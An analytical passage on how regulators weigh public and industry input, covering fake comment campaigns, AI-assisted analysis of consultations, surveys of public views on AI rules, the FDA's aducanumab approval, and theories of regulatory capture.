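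In the best-known American case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents each (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million fake comments against repeal. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million.

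The industry campaign had hired companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and said these people had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, but it said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

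The number of comments carries no legal weight in notice and comment, but a large number can help an official defend a decision he already wants to make. According to internal documents, the organisers of the paid comments wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

### Real people, borrowed words

Many identical submissions come from real people, and a regulator should not treat those as fraud. The political scientist Steven Balla has argued that legitimate advocacy groups run most mass comment campaigns, according to Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020).

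Template letters differ from fake comments, which carry an invented name or the name of someone who never agreed to it. Someone who sends a template letter has read a request, agreed with it and signed it, much as they would a petition. But the letters are not independent of one another. Three thousand copies contain one argument, and the number that arrive depends heavily on the size of the organiser's mailing list. In an earlier British consultation, on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

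A regulator that receives many copies of the same comment can answer the argument once and report the number of copies separately. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies group duplicates with software and encourage comments with multiple signatures.

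Some submissions are harder to classify. SEATCA's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* describes real vapers who repeated wording from a tobacco industry campaign. The campaign's advertisements did not mention that British American Tobacco backed it, so the vapers may have believed what they sent without knowing its source.

The Irish government heard that a vaping firm had offered money or other rewards for consultation submissions, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024). The department responsible had not collected identifying information, so it could not tell which responses were fraudulent and had to take respondents' word that they lived in Ireland. Stricter identity checks would have helped, but Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warns that every barrier against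 bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

Accusations of fakery can also become a way of dismissing opponents. Generation Without Tobacco's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) accuses manufacturers of passing off automatically generated responses as citizens' views. An opinion piece in The Critic criticizes a campaigner for telling the European Commission to disregard a consultation because of suspected bots. It cites a harm-reduction website's analysis, which found very little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. All of these sources take a side on tobacco, so their claims alone are not enough to establish whether responses were fake. A regulator that discards submissions as fake should publish as much of its evidence as it safely can.

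### What cleaning removes

Researchers and officials can also remove much of the public's input when they clean the data. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments to study the evidence in American AI consultations, then excluded 10,452 of them (76%) as too short to contain much substance. Individuals had written 8,327 of the excluded comments, or about 80%. The researchers then removed mass comment campaigns, unreadable files and supplementary documents, which left 2,664 comments, fewer than one in five of those collected.

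The study examined which sources people cite, so it made sense to exclude one-paragraph comments, which rarely cite anything. But the remaining comments are not a reliable record of what Americans told their government about AI.

Short comments can still be useful. A nurse might report that her hospital's AI alarm goes off forty times a night, which the developer may not have mentioned. Thousands of one-line comments on the same subject can alert a regulator to an issue its plans omit, as the White House's Action Plan omitted copyright.

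Consultation responses can also show how strongly people feel. This is relevant when a rule involves a value judgment, such as how many wrongful rejections are acceptable in exchange for faster hiring. A commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. That is reasonable for questions of value, although responses from people who choose to take part still can't show how common a view is.

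### Letting software read the responses

Officials neglect short comments partly because they cannot read everything. The UK government has built an AI tool called Consult that sorts responses into themes, and the Scottish Government was the first to use it. Government Technology's *“Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation* reports an estimate that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year across 500 consultations, work that costs £20 million in staff time.

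The health department used an older technique on the 27,921 vaping responses it considered genuine. Software grouped individuals' written answers by the words they shared. At least two officials then reviewed each group, with a sample of quotations, and decided its topic. Officials sorted organisations' answers by hand. An unusual argument from an organisation was therefore more likely to reach an official than one from an individual.

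A program that looks for common themes may miss a point that only one person makes, which is a legal risk for an American agency.

Canada relied on AI more heavily for its strategy consultation. The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), received about 64,600 answers from 11,300 participants, an average of fewer than six each on a 26-question form. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read the submissions and identified themes, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes the analysis as unbiased and months faster than traditional methods.

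The speed was a gain, but ISED published hardly any numbers about what people wanted. In its summary, ISED reported that respondents called for strict liability laws, but not how many did or whether businesses were among them. It could have compared the groups, as the European Commission did on liability, because 19% of respondents identified themselves as business representatives and 52% as interested Canadians.

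University of Alberta political scientist Attard-Frost complains in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED did not disclose its prompts, its classification criteria or how people checked the output. ISED also took some of the summary's text directly from the models. Attard-Frost thinks the summary presents real conflicts as a "false consensus". That is slightly unfair, because the summary does describe participants as divided between optimism and scepticism, but it doesn't show which view was more common.

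ISED did release the responses themselves, with names removed, so journalists could do their own keyword analysis. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found that participants cared about ethical harms roughly as much as about economic growth. Keyword counts are crude because they ignore what people meant by a word. A better check would be to have people code a random sample of responses by hand, and to publish how often the software agreed with them. The counts for each theme should then be broken down by type of respondent.

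### Asking people who did not volunteer

The people who respond to a consultation are volunteers, not a cross-section of the public, and this remains true however carefully officials clean and read their submissions. To get a cross-section, someone has to choose whom to ask.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They set quotas so that each national sample matched the population by age, gender and education. They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages instead of judging each feature separately.

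The participants saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either the government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, a participant might have to choose between a national proposal that prioritized safety and put companies in charge, and an international one that prioritized innovation and put governments in charge.

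Researchers can learn little from one such choice, because the two proposals differ in every respect. Over thousands of choices, however, safety appears about equally often with government control and with company control, and about equally often at the national and international level. Because these other features balance out, the researchers can compare how often people picked proposals that put safety first with how often they picked proposals that put innovation first.

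The gap favoured safety by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. These figures are averages over choices, so they do not mean 56% of people prefer safety. The same gap could come from a mild preference among most people or a strong preference among a few.

The experiment's results point in the same general direction as what individuals say in consultations. People favoured safety in all seven countries, although the result in China narrowly missed statistical significance. People in every country also tended to agree that AI requires regulation when asked directly.

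But this public is much less one-sided than the people who respond to consultations. People still chose the innovation-first proposal about 44% of the time. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and company control, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies overall. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Such people probably also write most organisations' submissions, which may explain a little of the difference between organisations' views and the public's.

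Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want, especially in the United States. That is a fair description of the priorities, but it sounds more dramatic than the ratings, since participants placed even the less popular features above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The experiment did not cover who should pay for harm or whose data developers may use, so it cannot show whether the public is as far from business on those issues as the consultations suggest.

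The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations, surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain for a 2025 report. Of these, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, and 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with companies to train AI. The data-sharing question was about public records, not scraped forum posts, but the answers suggest that worry about training data extends well beyond the people who answer consultations.

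### What a poll answer is worth

Survey samples are also partly self-selected, because people have to agree to take part. But they rarely join because of their views on AI rules, and quotas correct some of the remaining imbalance.

Wording is a more stubborn problem. In the vaping consultation, 80% of respondents agreed that there should be restrictions on disposable vapes and 69% agreed that those restrictions should take the form of a ban, so a minister could quote either figure.

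"AI requires regulation" is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawbacks. Support would probably fall if the question mentioned higher insurance premiums or a six-month wait for new models. The conjoint experiment partly avoids this problem by making people give up one thing to get another. But both proposals in each pair were forms of regulation, so nobody could choose no regulation. "Safety" and "innovation" are also vague enough for people to read their own hopes and fears into them.

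Pollsters also can't rely on answers to very specific questions about a subject that few people have studied, because someone who has never heard of a rebuttable presumption may still tick a box about one. Better-informed people wouldn't necessarily side with developers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, though this is only a correlation. To learn what people would think if they knew more, a government has to give them the evidence and time to discuss it before asking, as in a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot.

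## How do medicines regulators weigh companies, patients and independent scientists?

Medicines regulators usually have more evidence to work with than governments have had when consulting on AI. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it on patients and hand over the results, so when the company, patients and scientists disagree about the drug, they are arguing about the same trials. When the European Commission consulted on liability for AI, it had no court cases to cite, and the British government had no reliable estimate of how many creators would use a copyright opt-out. Respondents mostly offered predictions.

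In the United States, the company bears the burden of proving that its drug works. Since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews. Before a large trial begins, the company names a primary endpoint, the measurement used to judge whether the trial succeeded. Doctors then give patients either the drug or a comparison treatment at random. The company submits the results for individual patients, and FDA statisticians run their own analysis. If the evidence falls short, the FDA can keep the drug off the market.

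Developers can release most AI systems without passing a comparable test. AI medical devices are a partial exception because the FDA reviews many of them before sale.

### The committee and the public hearing

The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outsiders on difficult decisions. Most members are clinicians and researchers (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). The law also requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has appointed a patient representative too. The committee reads briefing documents, hears from the company and FDA staff, and votes on questions the FDA has written. The FDA usually follows the vote but does not have to.

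Each meeting includes an open public hearing, where anyone can ask for a few minutes to speak to people who have already read the evidence.

The FDA's conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for committee members with a direct financial stake, who need a waiver to take part. The agency treats an active role in a charity funded by the drug's maker less strictly, as an "appearance issue". It can authorise the member to take part, and it has never published these authorisations. The FDA does not screen speakers at the public hearing for conflicts of interest. The chair asks them to disclose financial ties, but they may decline and still speak.

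### Two trials of one drug

The American company Biogen developed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to slow Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid plaques, which are clumps of protein in the brain. It started two large trials of the same design in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, because an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail. Biogen then analysed a larger dataset. Patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than patients on a placebo in one trial, Study 302, but not in the other, Study 301.

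On 6 November 2020, the FDA took Biogen's application for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab to its advisory committee on nervous system drugs. It first asked whether Study 302 provided strong evidence of effectiveness "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301". One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain (BioSpace, *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen's Alzheimer's Treatment*). Its last question was whether Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence once members had considered everything else. Nobody said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain (Alzheimer Europe, *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*). Members also criticised the wording of the questions and a briefing document that mixed the FDA's views with Biogen's (Oakes, 2020, *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*).

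Most of the 16 speakers at the public hearing wanted the FDA to approve aducanumab (Pink Sheet's *Patient Support May Have Helped Push Aduhelm Toward Approval*). Some said symptoms had returned when the trials ended. The Alzheimer's Association argued that another trial would delay access by four years (Pink Sheet's *Flaws of Virtual Advisory Committees Highlighted at Aducanumab Panel*). The patient group UsAgainstAlzheimer's warned that rejection would "crush the hopes of millions of patients and caregivers".

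Four years can be most of the time someone with early Alzheimer's has left to live independently, so patients had good reason to give delay more weight than a statistician would. But a patient who felt better on the drug could not know how she would have felt without it, which is why trials have a placebo group.

### The approval

In April 2021 an internal FDA council reacted unfavourably to giving aducanumab standard approval. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease qualify on a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan result, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must confirm the benefit afterwards. Because aducanumab clearly reduced plaque, the FDA approved it on 7 June 2021 and gave Biogen until February 2030 to report on a confirmatory trial.

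Dunn (2021), the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, defends the decision in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's Disease*, a memo to the committee's chair. Dunn argues that the conflicting trials had left doubt about the benefit, and that accelerated approval exists for drugs whose benefit is still uncertain. Dunn adds that patients had a "tremendous unmet medical need", and that they, their families and their doctors would decide whether to use the drug.

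This was not a good answer, because the link between plaque and decline was not well established. Several other drugs aimed at amyloid had already failed in large trials. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* (Greenberg, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that a senior FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not considering accelerated approval. Its members therefore never discussed the point on which the approval came to depend. Three of them resigned, and some said the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*.

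The FDA also cited patients' willingness to accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access. The effect of their appeals is hard to judge, because the agency had been working closely with Biogen long before the hearing. Congressional staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020, many of them without proper records. In October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it to the company's section of the joint briefing document.

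An internal FDA review found that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the company's application were appropriate, given the need for treatments. It also concluded that the agency should not have used a joint document with Biogen when its own statisticians disagreed with its neuroscientists. The document the committee read underplayed this disagreement.

The FDA itself recommended that the label for Biogen's drug cover everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Some Biogen staff worried privately that this would damage the company's credibility, but the company planned not to object. The label was narrowed to early-stage patients a month after approval, following public criticism.

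The health department's inspector general later checked whether similar problems had affected other drugs. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies concerns about 3 of the 24 accelerated approvals it reviewed, including aducanumab. BioPharma Dive reports that the office picked ten of the drugs because people had flagged them as potentially problematic and the other 14 at random, so the result does not show that one in eight accelerated approvals is suspect. The FDA agreed to document its meetings with companies better. It rejected a recommendation to define when its internal council must advise on an application, and the inspector general closed that recommendation unimplemented in May 2026.

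### Patients and the people who pay

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, while an independent research organisation had estimated a fair price at $3,000 to $8,400. Most patients would be on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. In November 2021, Medicare raised premiums for everyone enrolled in its medical insurance to cover the expected cost.

In January 2022 Medicare proposed paying for this type of drug only when patients received it in approved studies. Greenberg and colleagues analysed the 9,957 comments Medicare published on the proposal. The table covers commenters who wrote their own text and took a position on payment.

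| Group (number taking a position) | No coverage | Coverage only in studies | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers of people with Alzheimer's (226) | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Alzheimer's patient organisations (21) | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| Drug companies and their associations (14) | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| Clinicians and other health workers (277) | 25% | 49% | 26% |
| Academics (102) | 21% | 65% | 15% |
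| Medicare beneficiaries (96) | 55% | 36% | 8% |

Families were about as likely as drug companies to want full coverage, and most academics opposed it. A regulator could not have assumed that the public and business were on opposite sides. Medicare beneficiaries, who would help pay for the drug through their premiums, were the group most opposed. The affected public therefore included groups with opposing interests, and one person could belong to both.

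Only 7 of the 9,957 comments came from people who said they had Alzheimer's. Two-thirds of commenters didn't say who they were, so the groups in the table are also small, and they are based on how commenters described themselves.

Among individually written comments that took a position, 31% opposed any coverage, 37% favoured coverage in studies and 31% wanted full coverage. When form letters were included, opposition rose to 82%.

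In April 2022, Medicare kept the study requirement but dropped a rule confining trials to hospital outpatient facilities. Many commenters had said the rule would exclude patients in underserved areas. Medicare also acknowledged that studies might need to include people with Down's syndrome, roughly half of whom develop Alzheimer's by their sixties, after receiving about 1,800 comments about them. The organised campaign behind those comments had pointed out a specific gap in the proposal, which was more useful to Medicare than another count of people for or against it.

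Aducanumab earned Biogen $3 million in 2021, but the company had hoped it would earn as much as $18 billion a year at its peak. Biogen (2024) announced in January 2024 that it would move its resources to other Alzheimer's treatments, and it stopped selling aducanumab and ended the confirmatory trial. The company said that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness and that it had failed to find a partner or outside funding (Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024)).

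The withdrawal did not prove the committee right, because the trial that might have settled the matter never finished. Two later drugs that also clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed the disease and won ordinary approval, although Greenberg and colleagues describe the benefit as small, perhaps too small for families to notice. These results make the bet on plaque look less reckless than it did in 2021, but they do not strengthen the evidence for aducanumab.

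Scientists also still disagree about anti-amyloid antibodies. In *The controversy around anti-amyloid antibodies for treating Alzheimer's disease*, John Hardy of University College London says the critics are generally not major figures in Alzheimer's research. Another specialist, Howard, calls the 2021 approval "perverse".

### Who pays for the speakers

John Dwyer told the FDA's 2020 hearing on aducanumab that more than a dozen of his relatives had suffered or died from Alzheimer's. He also disclosed that Biogen helped fund his organisation, the Global Alzheimer's Platform Foundation (2020), which urged approval of the drug. In *NCHR Statement at FDA Alzheimer's Advisory Committee Meeting On Aducanumab*, Zuckerman (2020) told the same hearing that her research centre accepts no money from companies whose products it examines. Such disclosures help a committee decide how much to rely on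 a speaker, but the committee cannot tell from them whether Dwyer would have said anything different without the funding.

*Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed two studies of patients and advocates who speak at drug meetings. In one, Abola and Prasad examined 103 who spoke at 28 meetings on cancer drugs between 2009 and 2014. Thirty-one disclosed a financial tie, and the researchers found undisclosed ties for two more. None of the speakers who did not support approval reported a tie to the company seeking it.

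McCoy and colleagues examined 112 speaker appearances at 15 meetings on painkillers and anaesthetics between 2009 and 2017. They found conflicts of interest in 28 (25%), six of them undisclosed. The odds of supporting approval were about six times as high for speakers who disclosed a conflict as for those who did not, though the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.3 and 29.

These studies show that ties are common and are associated with support for the drug, but they cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. Most of the disclosed conflicts in the painkiller study involved travel and other meeting expenses, and a company has a reason to fly in patients who did well in its trial. Nobody pays for travel for the patients who got worse or left the trial because of side effects, so the committee hears an unrepresentative group of patients even if every speaker tells the truth.

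The lay members of the committees often have ties to drug companies too. Kanter and Mankowitz studied 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that took drug company money that year. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The real shares are probably higher, because the researchers assumed that an organisation had no such donors if they could not find a list of its donors.

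On the committee for nervous system drugs, the consumer representative had a tie to some industry-funded group at 89% of meetings. The committee still voted overwhelmingly against aducanumab, so such ties don't guarantee a company the result it wants. They could also work against a company if they involve its competitors. In an earlier study of patient and consumer representatives at 167 meetings, which Khabsa and colleagues also cover, only 7 of 61 conflicts involved the maker of the drug under discussion, while 28 involved a direct competitor.

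### Measuring what patients would accept

Patients at a hearing say both that a drug works, which a trial can test better than they can, and that its benefits are worth the risks, which they are well placed to judge. The FDA has tried to measure patients' views on that trade-off separately, using discrete-choice surveys. These work much like Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation, except that people choose between treatments.

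The FDA's first survey of this kind to inform device approvals concerned weight loss. Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, questioned 540 American adults with obesity. A simplified choice, invented here for illustration, would look like this:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 10% of body weight | 20% of body weight |
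| How long it lasts | Five years | Five years |
| Operation | Through the mouth, without cuts | Keyhole surgery |
| Risk of dying from it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who picks B accepts an operation and a higher risk of death in return for losing more weight. From many such choices with varying features, researchers can estimate how much extra weight loss makes up for a given risk. Ho and colleagues calculated that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years.

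The FDA took the survey into account in January 2015 when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. The device had missed its main target, which was for patients to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than a control group. They lost 8.5 points more. The FDA explained that some patients in the survey were willing to accept the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to provide.

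Surveying patients this way is more disciplined than holding an open hearing, because the researchers select people for their condition rather than their wish to speak. It also reveals differences among patients, so a regulator can approve a device for people who would accept the risk without pretending that everyone would. But hypothetical choices are easier than real ones, and the survey could help only because the trial had already measured how much weight people lost. A similar survey on aducanumab could have shown how much risk of brain swelling patients would accept for a slower decline, but not whether the drug slowed their decline.

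Researchers have since extended the approach. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018) weighted trial results for epilepsy drugs by patients' preferences and compared the resulting ranking with the purely clinical one. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) used discrete choices to inform regulatory decisions on devices that attach artificial legs to the body.

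### Who may see the trial reports

Shared evidence is less useful if only the company and the regulator can read it. A trial's clinical study report describes the methods, results and side effects in far more detail than a journal article. For years the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, often refused to release such documents. The European Ombudsman called these refusals maladministration, and in 2010 the EMA adopted a more open policy on requests for documents.

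The European Medicines Agency then proposed publishing clinical trial reports without waiting for requests. In November 2012 its director, Guido Rasi, told a workshop that the agency had already decided to publish trial data and only had to settle how (*Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*). The agency released a draft policy, Policy 0070, for consultation in June 2013.

Researchers wanted the reports so they could check published claims and find results that companies had left out. Companies feared that rivals would copy the reports to win approval in other countries, according to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*. Publication also risked exposing trial participants. In July 2013, *The Guardian* reported on a leaked memo in which industry associations planned to mobilise patient groups to raise concerns about data reuse. The American and European associations issued their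 own data-sharing principles in January 2014, which *Developing the Clarity and Openness in Reporting* cites as a sign that the industry accepted responsible sharing in general.

The EMA adopted a compromise in October 2014. It would publish the reports, with participants' identities protected, but postpone the release of data on individual patients. Companies could ask to black out commercially confidential passages, and the agency would decide whether their reasons were good enough. Earlier that year the EMA had planned to let people read the reports only on screen. After researchers and the Ombudsman protested, it agreed to allow downloads for non-commercial research. Nobody could use the reports to seek approval for a rival drug.

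This worked better than the British opt-out for creators because the two sides' needs were mostly compatible. Companies could keep real trade secrets while researchers read the results. Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, point out a remaining weakness in the anonymisation guidance, which did not clearly define how useful the published reports must still be to researchers.

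The policy took effect in January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. In December 2018 the EMA suspended publication because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam, though it later made exceptions for COVID-19 products. It resumed in September 2023, at first only for drugs with new active substances. For almost five years, researchers got few new reports through the policy, even though the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that companies could not presume whole reports to be confidential.

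### Industry fees and the second set of meetings

The FDA depends on the companies it regulates for much of its money. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines and other goals for its reviews. The fees now cover most of the cost of its human drug reviews. Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027.

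The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the Act with cutting reviews from an average of more than 29 months to a median of 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs. An average and a median are not directly comparable, and other things changed over those three decades. Still, having more reviewers probably made approvals faster, which helps patients as well as companies when the drugs work.

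The FDA negotiates the goals with industry and holds separate discussions with patient and consumer groups, which the law requires at least monthly (AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked instead for "full and equal participation" in the main negotiations (*Comments regarding the beginning of negotiations regarding PDUFA VIII*).

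It did not get this. The separate meetings began in November 2025, when the FDA explained the process and listened to suggestions (FDA, 2025). After the December meeting, FDA officials summarised the groups' comments for industry negotiators (FDA, 2025). More than 30 groups attended in February 2026 (FDA, 2026). By April the agency was presenting a proposed agreement to them. FDA minutes show that the groups raised concerns about transparency and asked for independent researchers to have access to data (FDA, 2026). At a half-hour meeting on 20 May, the FDA confirmed that negotiations with industry were over and pointed the groups to the formal comment periods still to come (FDA, 2026).

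The FDA published the proposed commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 in August (Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). The Chamber of Commerce welcomed several of them, including extra meetings with companies to resolve factory problems before they delay a drug. Public groups can still ask Congress for changes, but the FDA and industry have already agreed to the commitments.

### What could carry over to AI

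Requiring evidence before sale, as medicines regulators do, would work best for AI systems with one clear purpose. A regulator could require the developer of a recruitment tool to test it on a standard set of applications and report how often it wrongly rejects qualified people, by age, sex and disability. Employers and applicants might still disagree about how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, but they would at least know the rate. The regulator could also use a discrete-choice survey to learn how job seekers would trade accuracy against speed or privacy.

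The EMA's approach to trial reports would also suit AI evaluations. Developers could submit full reports and request specific redactions, and the regulator would decide what stays secret. Requiring disclosure of interests would be even easier. *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework*, a study of responses to the FDA's plans for AI medical devices, recommends that the agency ask commenters to declare their interests. The aducanumab case suggests two more simple precautions, keeping a record of every meeting with the developer and asking outside experts about the actual grounds for the decision.

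A general-purpose AI model is much harder to test in a trial than a drug is. It has many uses, so the trial would have no obvious primary endpoint, and its developer may change it after release. A trial of a few thousand users could miss a rare but disastrous misuse, and it would reveal little about what happens to illustrators when millions of people can generate pictures. It might help estimate how much income those illustrators would lose, but it could not show whether they deserve payment for their work.

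Consent also works differently for AI than for medicines. A patient who takes a risky drug hopes to benefit from it herself, so her willingness to accept the risk deserves a lot of weight. A job applicant bears the risk of a faulty AI screening tool, while the employer gets most of the benefit. The employer's tolerance for error is no substitute for the applicant's, and she often has no way to refuse the screening.

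AI regulators also usually lack a second check like Medicare, which could decline to pay for a drug that the FDA had approved. Public bodies could similarly decline to buy an approved AI system, but private customers could still use it. Fees from developers could pay for the expert staff an AI regulator would need to check the evidence. If the fees came with negotiated goals, as they do at the FDA, affected groups would need to take part in the negotiations between the regulator and the developers.

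## When does industry influence become regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. People often use the term more loosely for close relationships between regulators and companies, such as the FDA's work with Biogen over aducanumab or its negotiations with drug companies over the goals attached to their fees. Companies will always try to shape the rules they have to follow, and they often have information that officials need, so a regulator needs some way to tell persuasion from capture.

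### Ten companies and a million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a few large interests usually organise better than many small ones. Suppose a liability rule would cost ten AI developers €10 million each and save a million people €100 each, so each side has €100 million at stake. A lobbying campaign costing €1 million would lower the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth €2 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign alone.

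An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth €20 million to the public but only €20 to each member, and nobody would spend €1 million to gain €20. A person asked to contribute one euro can also reason that it won't affect the outcome, and that she will benefit from the rule whether or not she pays. As Olson (2008) puts it in *collective action*, a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

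Large groups can overcome this problem by offering "selective incentives", benefits that only contributors receive. Professional associations, for example, give their members journals, insurance and referrals. This helps explain why publishers and illustrators had organisations ready to fight over training data, while job applicants rejected by software have none. Olson also noted that the member with the most to gain tends to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of the group's effort, while smaller members benefit for free. If the member that pays also writes the group's message, an industry's position will mostly be that of its largest firms.

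Olson's theory predicts less accurately who answers consultations. Individuals vastly outnumbered companies in the comments on the US AI Action Plan, though no individual could expect to change the plan. People write because they are angry, and filling in a web form takes little effort. The theory applies better to expensive work, such as commissioning an economic study or sending a lawyer to every meeting for a year.

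### Why an industry might want rules

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, went further in 1971. His central claim in *The theory of economic regulation* is that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A political party needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Most voters won't study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, so a politician loses little by granting it to the industry and may face a well-funded opponent if he refuses.

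Stigler thought that industries usually prefer control over new competitors to cash subsidies. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and he estimated that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies. But a subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it with them.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Limits were stricter where railways depended on short hauls, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors explained half of the variation between states' limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that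 served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000.

The Texan rule is hard to explain without the railways. The statistics support Stigler's main claim less well, because they suggest that farmers and road conditions also mattered. An anniversary article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his paper. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture".

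### What a charge of capture has to prove

Stigler believed that researchers should infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. If railways gained from weight limits, then the limits existed to help railways. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this reasoning. Almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

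1. Define the public interest in the case at hand, in terms specific enough for others to show that the definition is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A rule that matches the industry's wishes does not by itself meet any of these requirements. Officials may have made a mistake, reached the same view for their own reasons, or adopted a rule that helps the public and also happens to help companies. The European Commission rejected a reversed burden of proof for AI harm, as most business respondents wanted, but it kept another measure that just as many of them opposed. The White House's AI Action Plan gave large developers much of what they had asked for, but the president had set its direction before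 they commented.

Evidence of intent is not enough to establish capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He wrote that it could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railways had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected them to.

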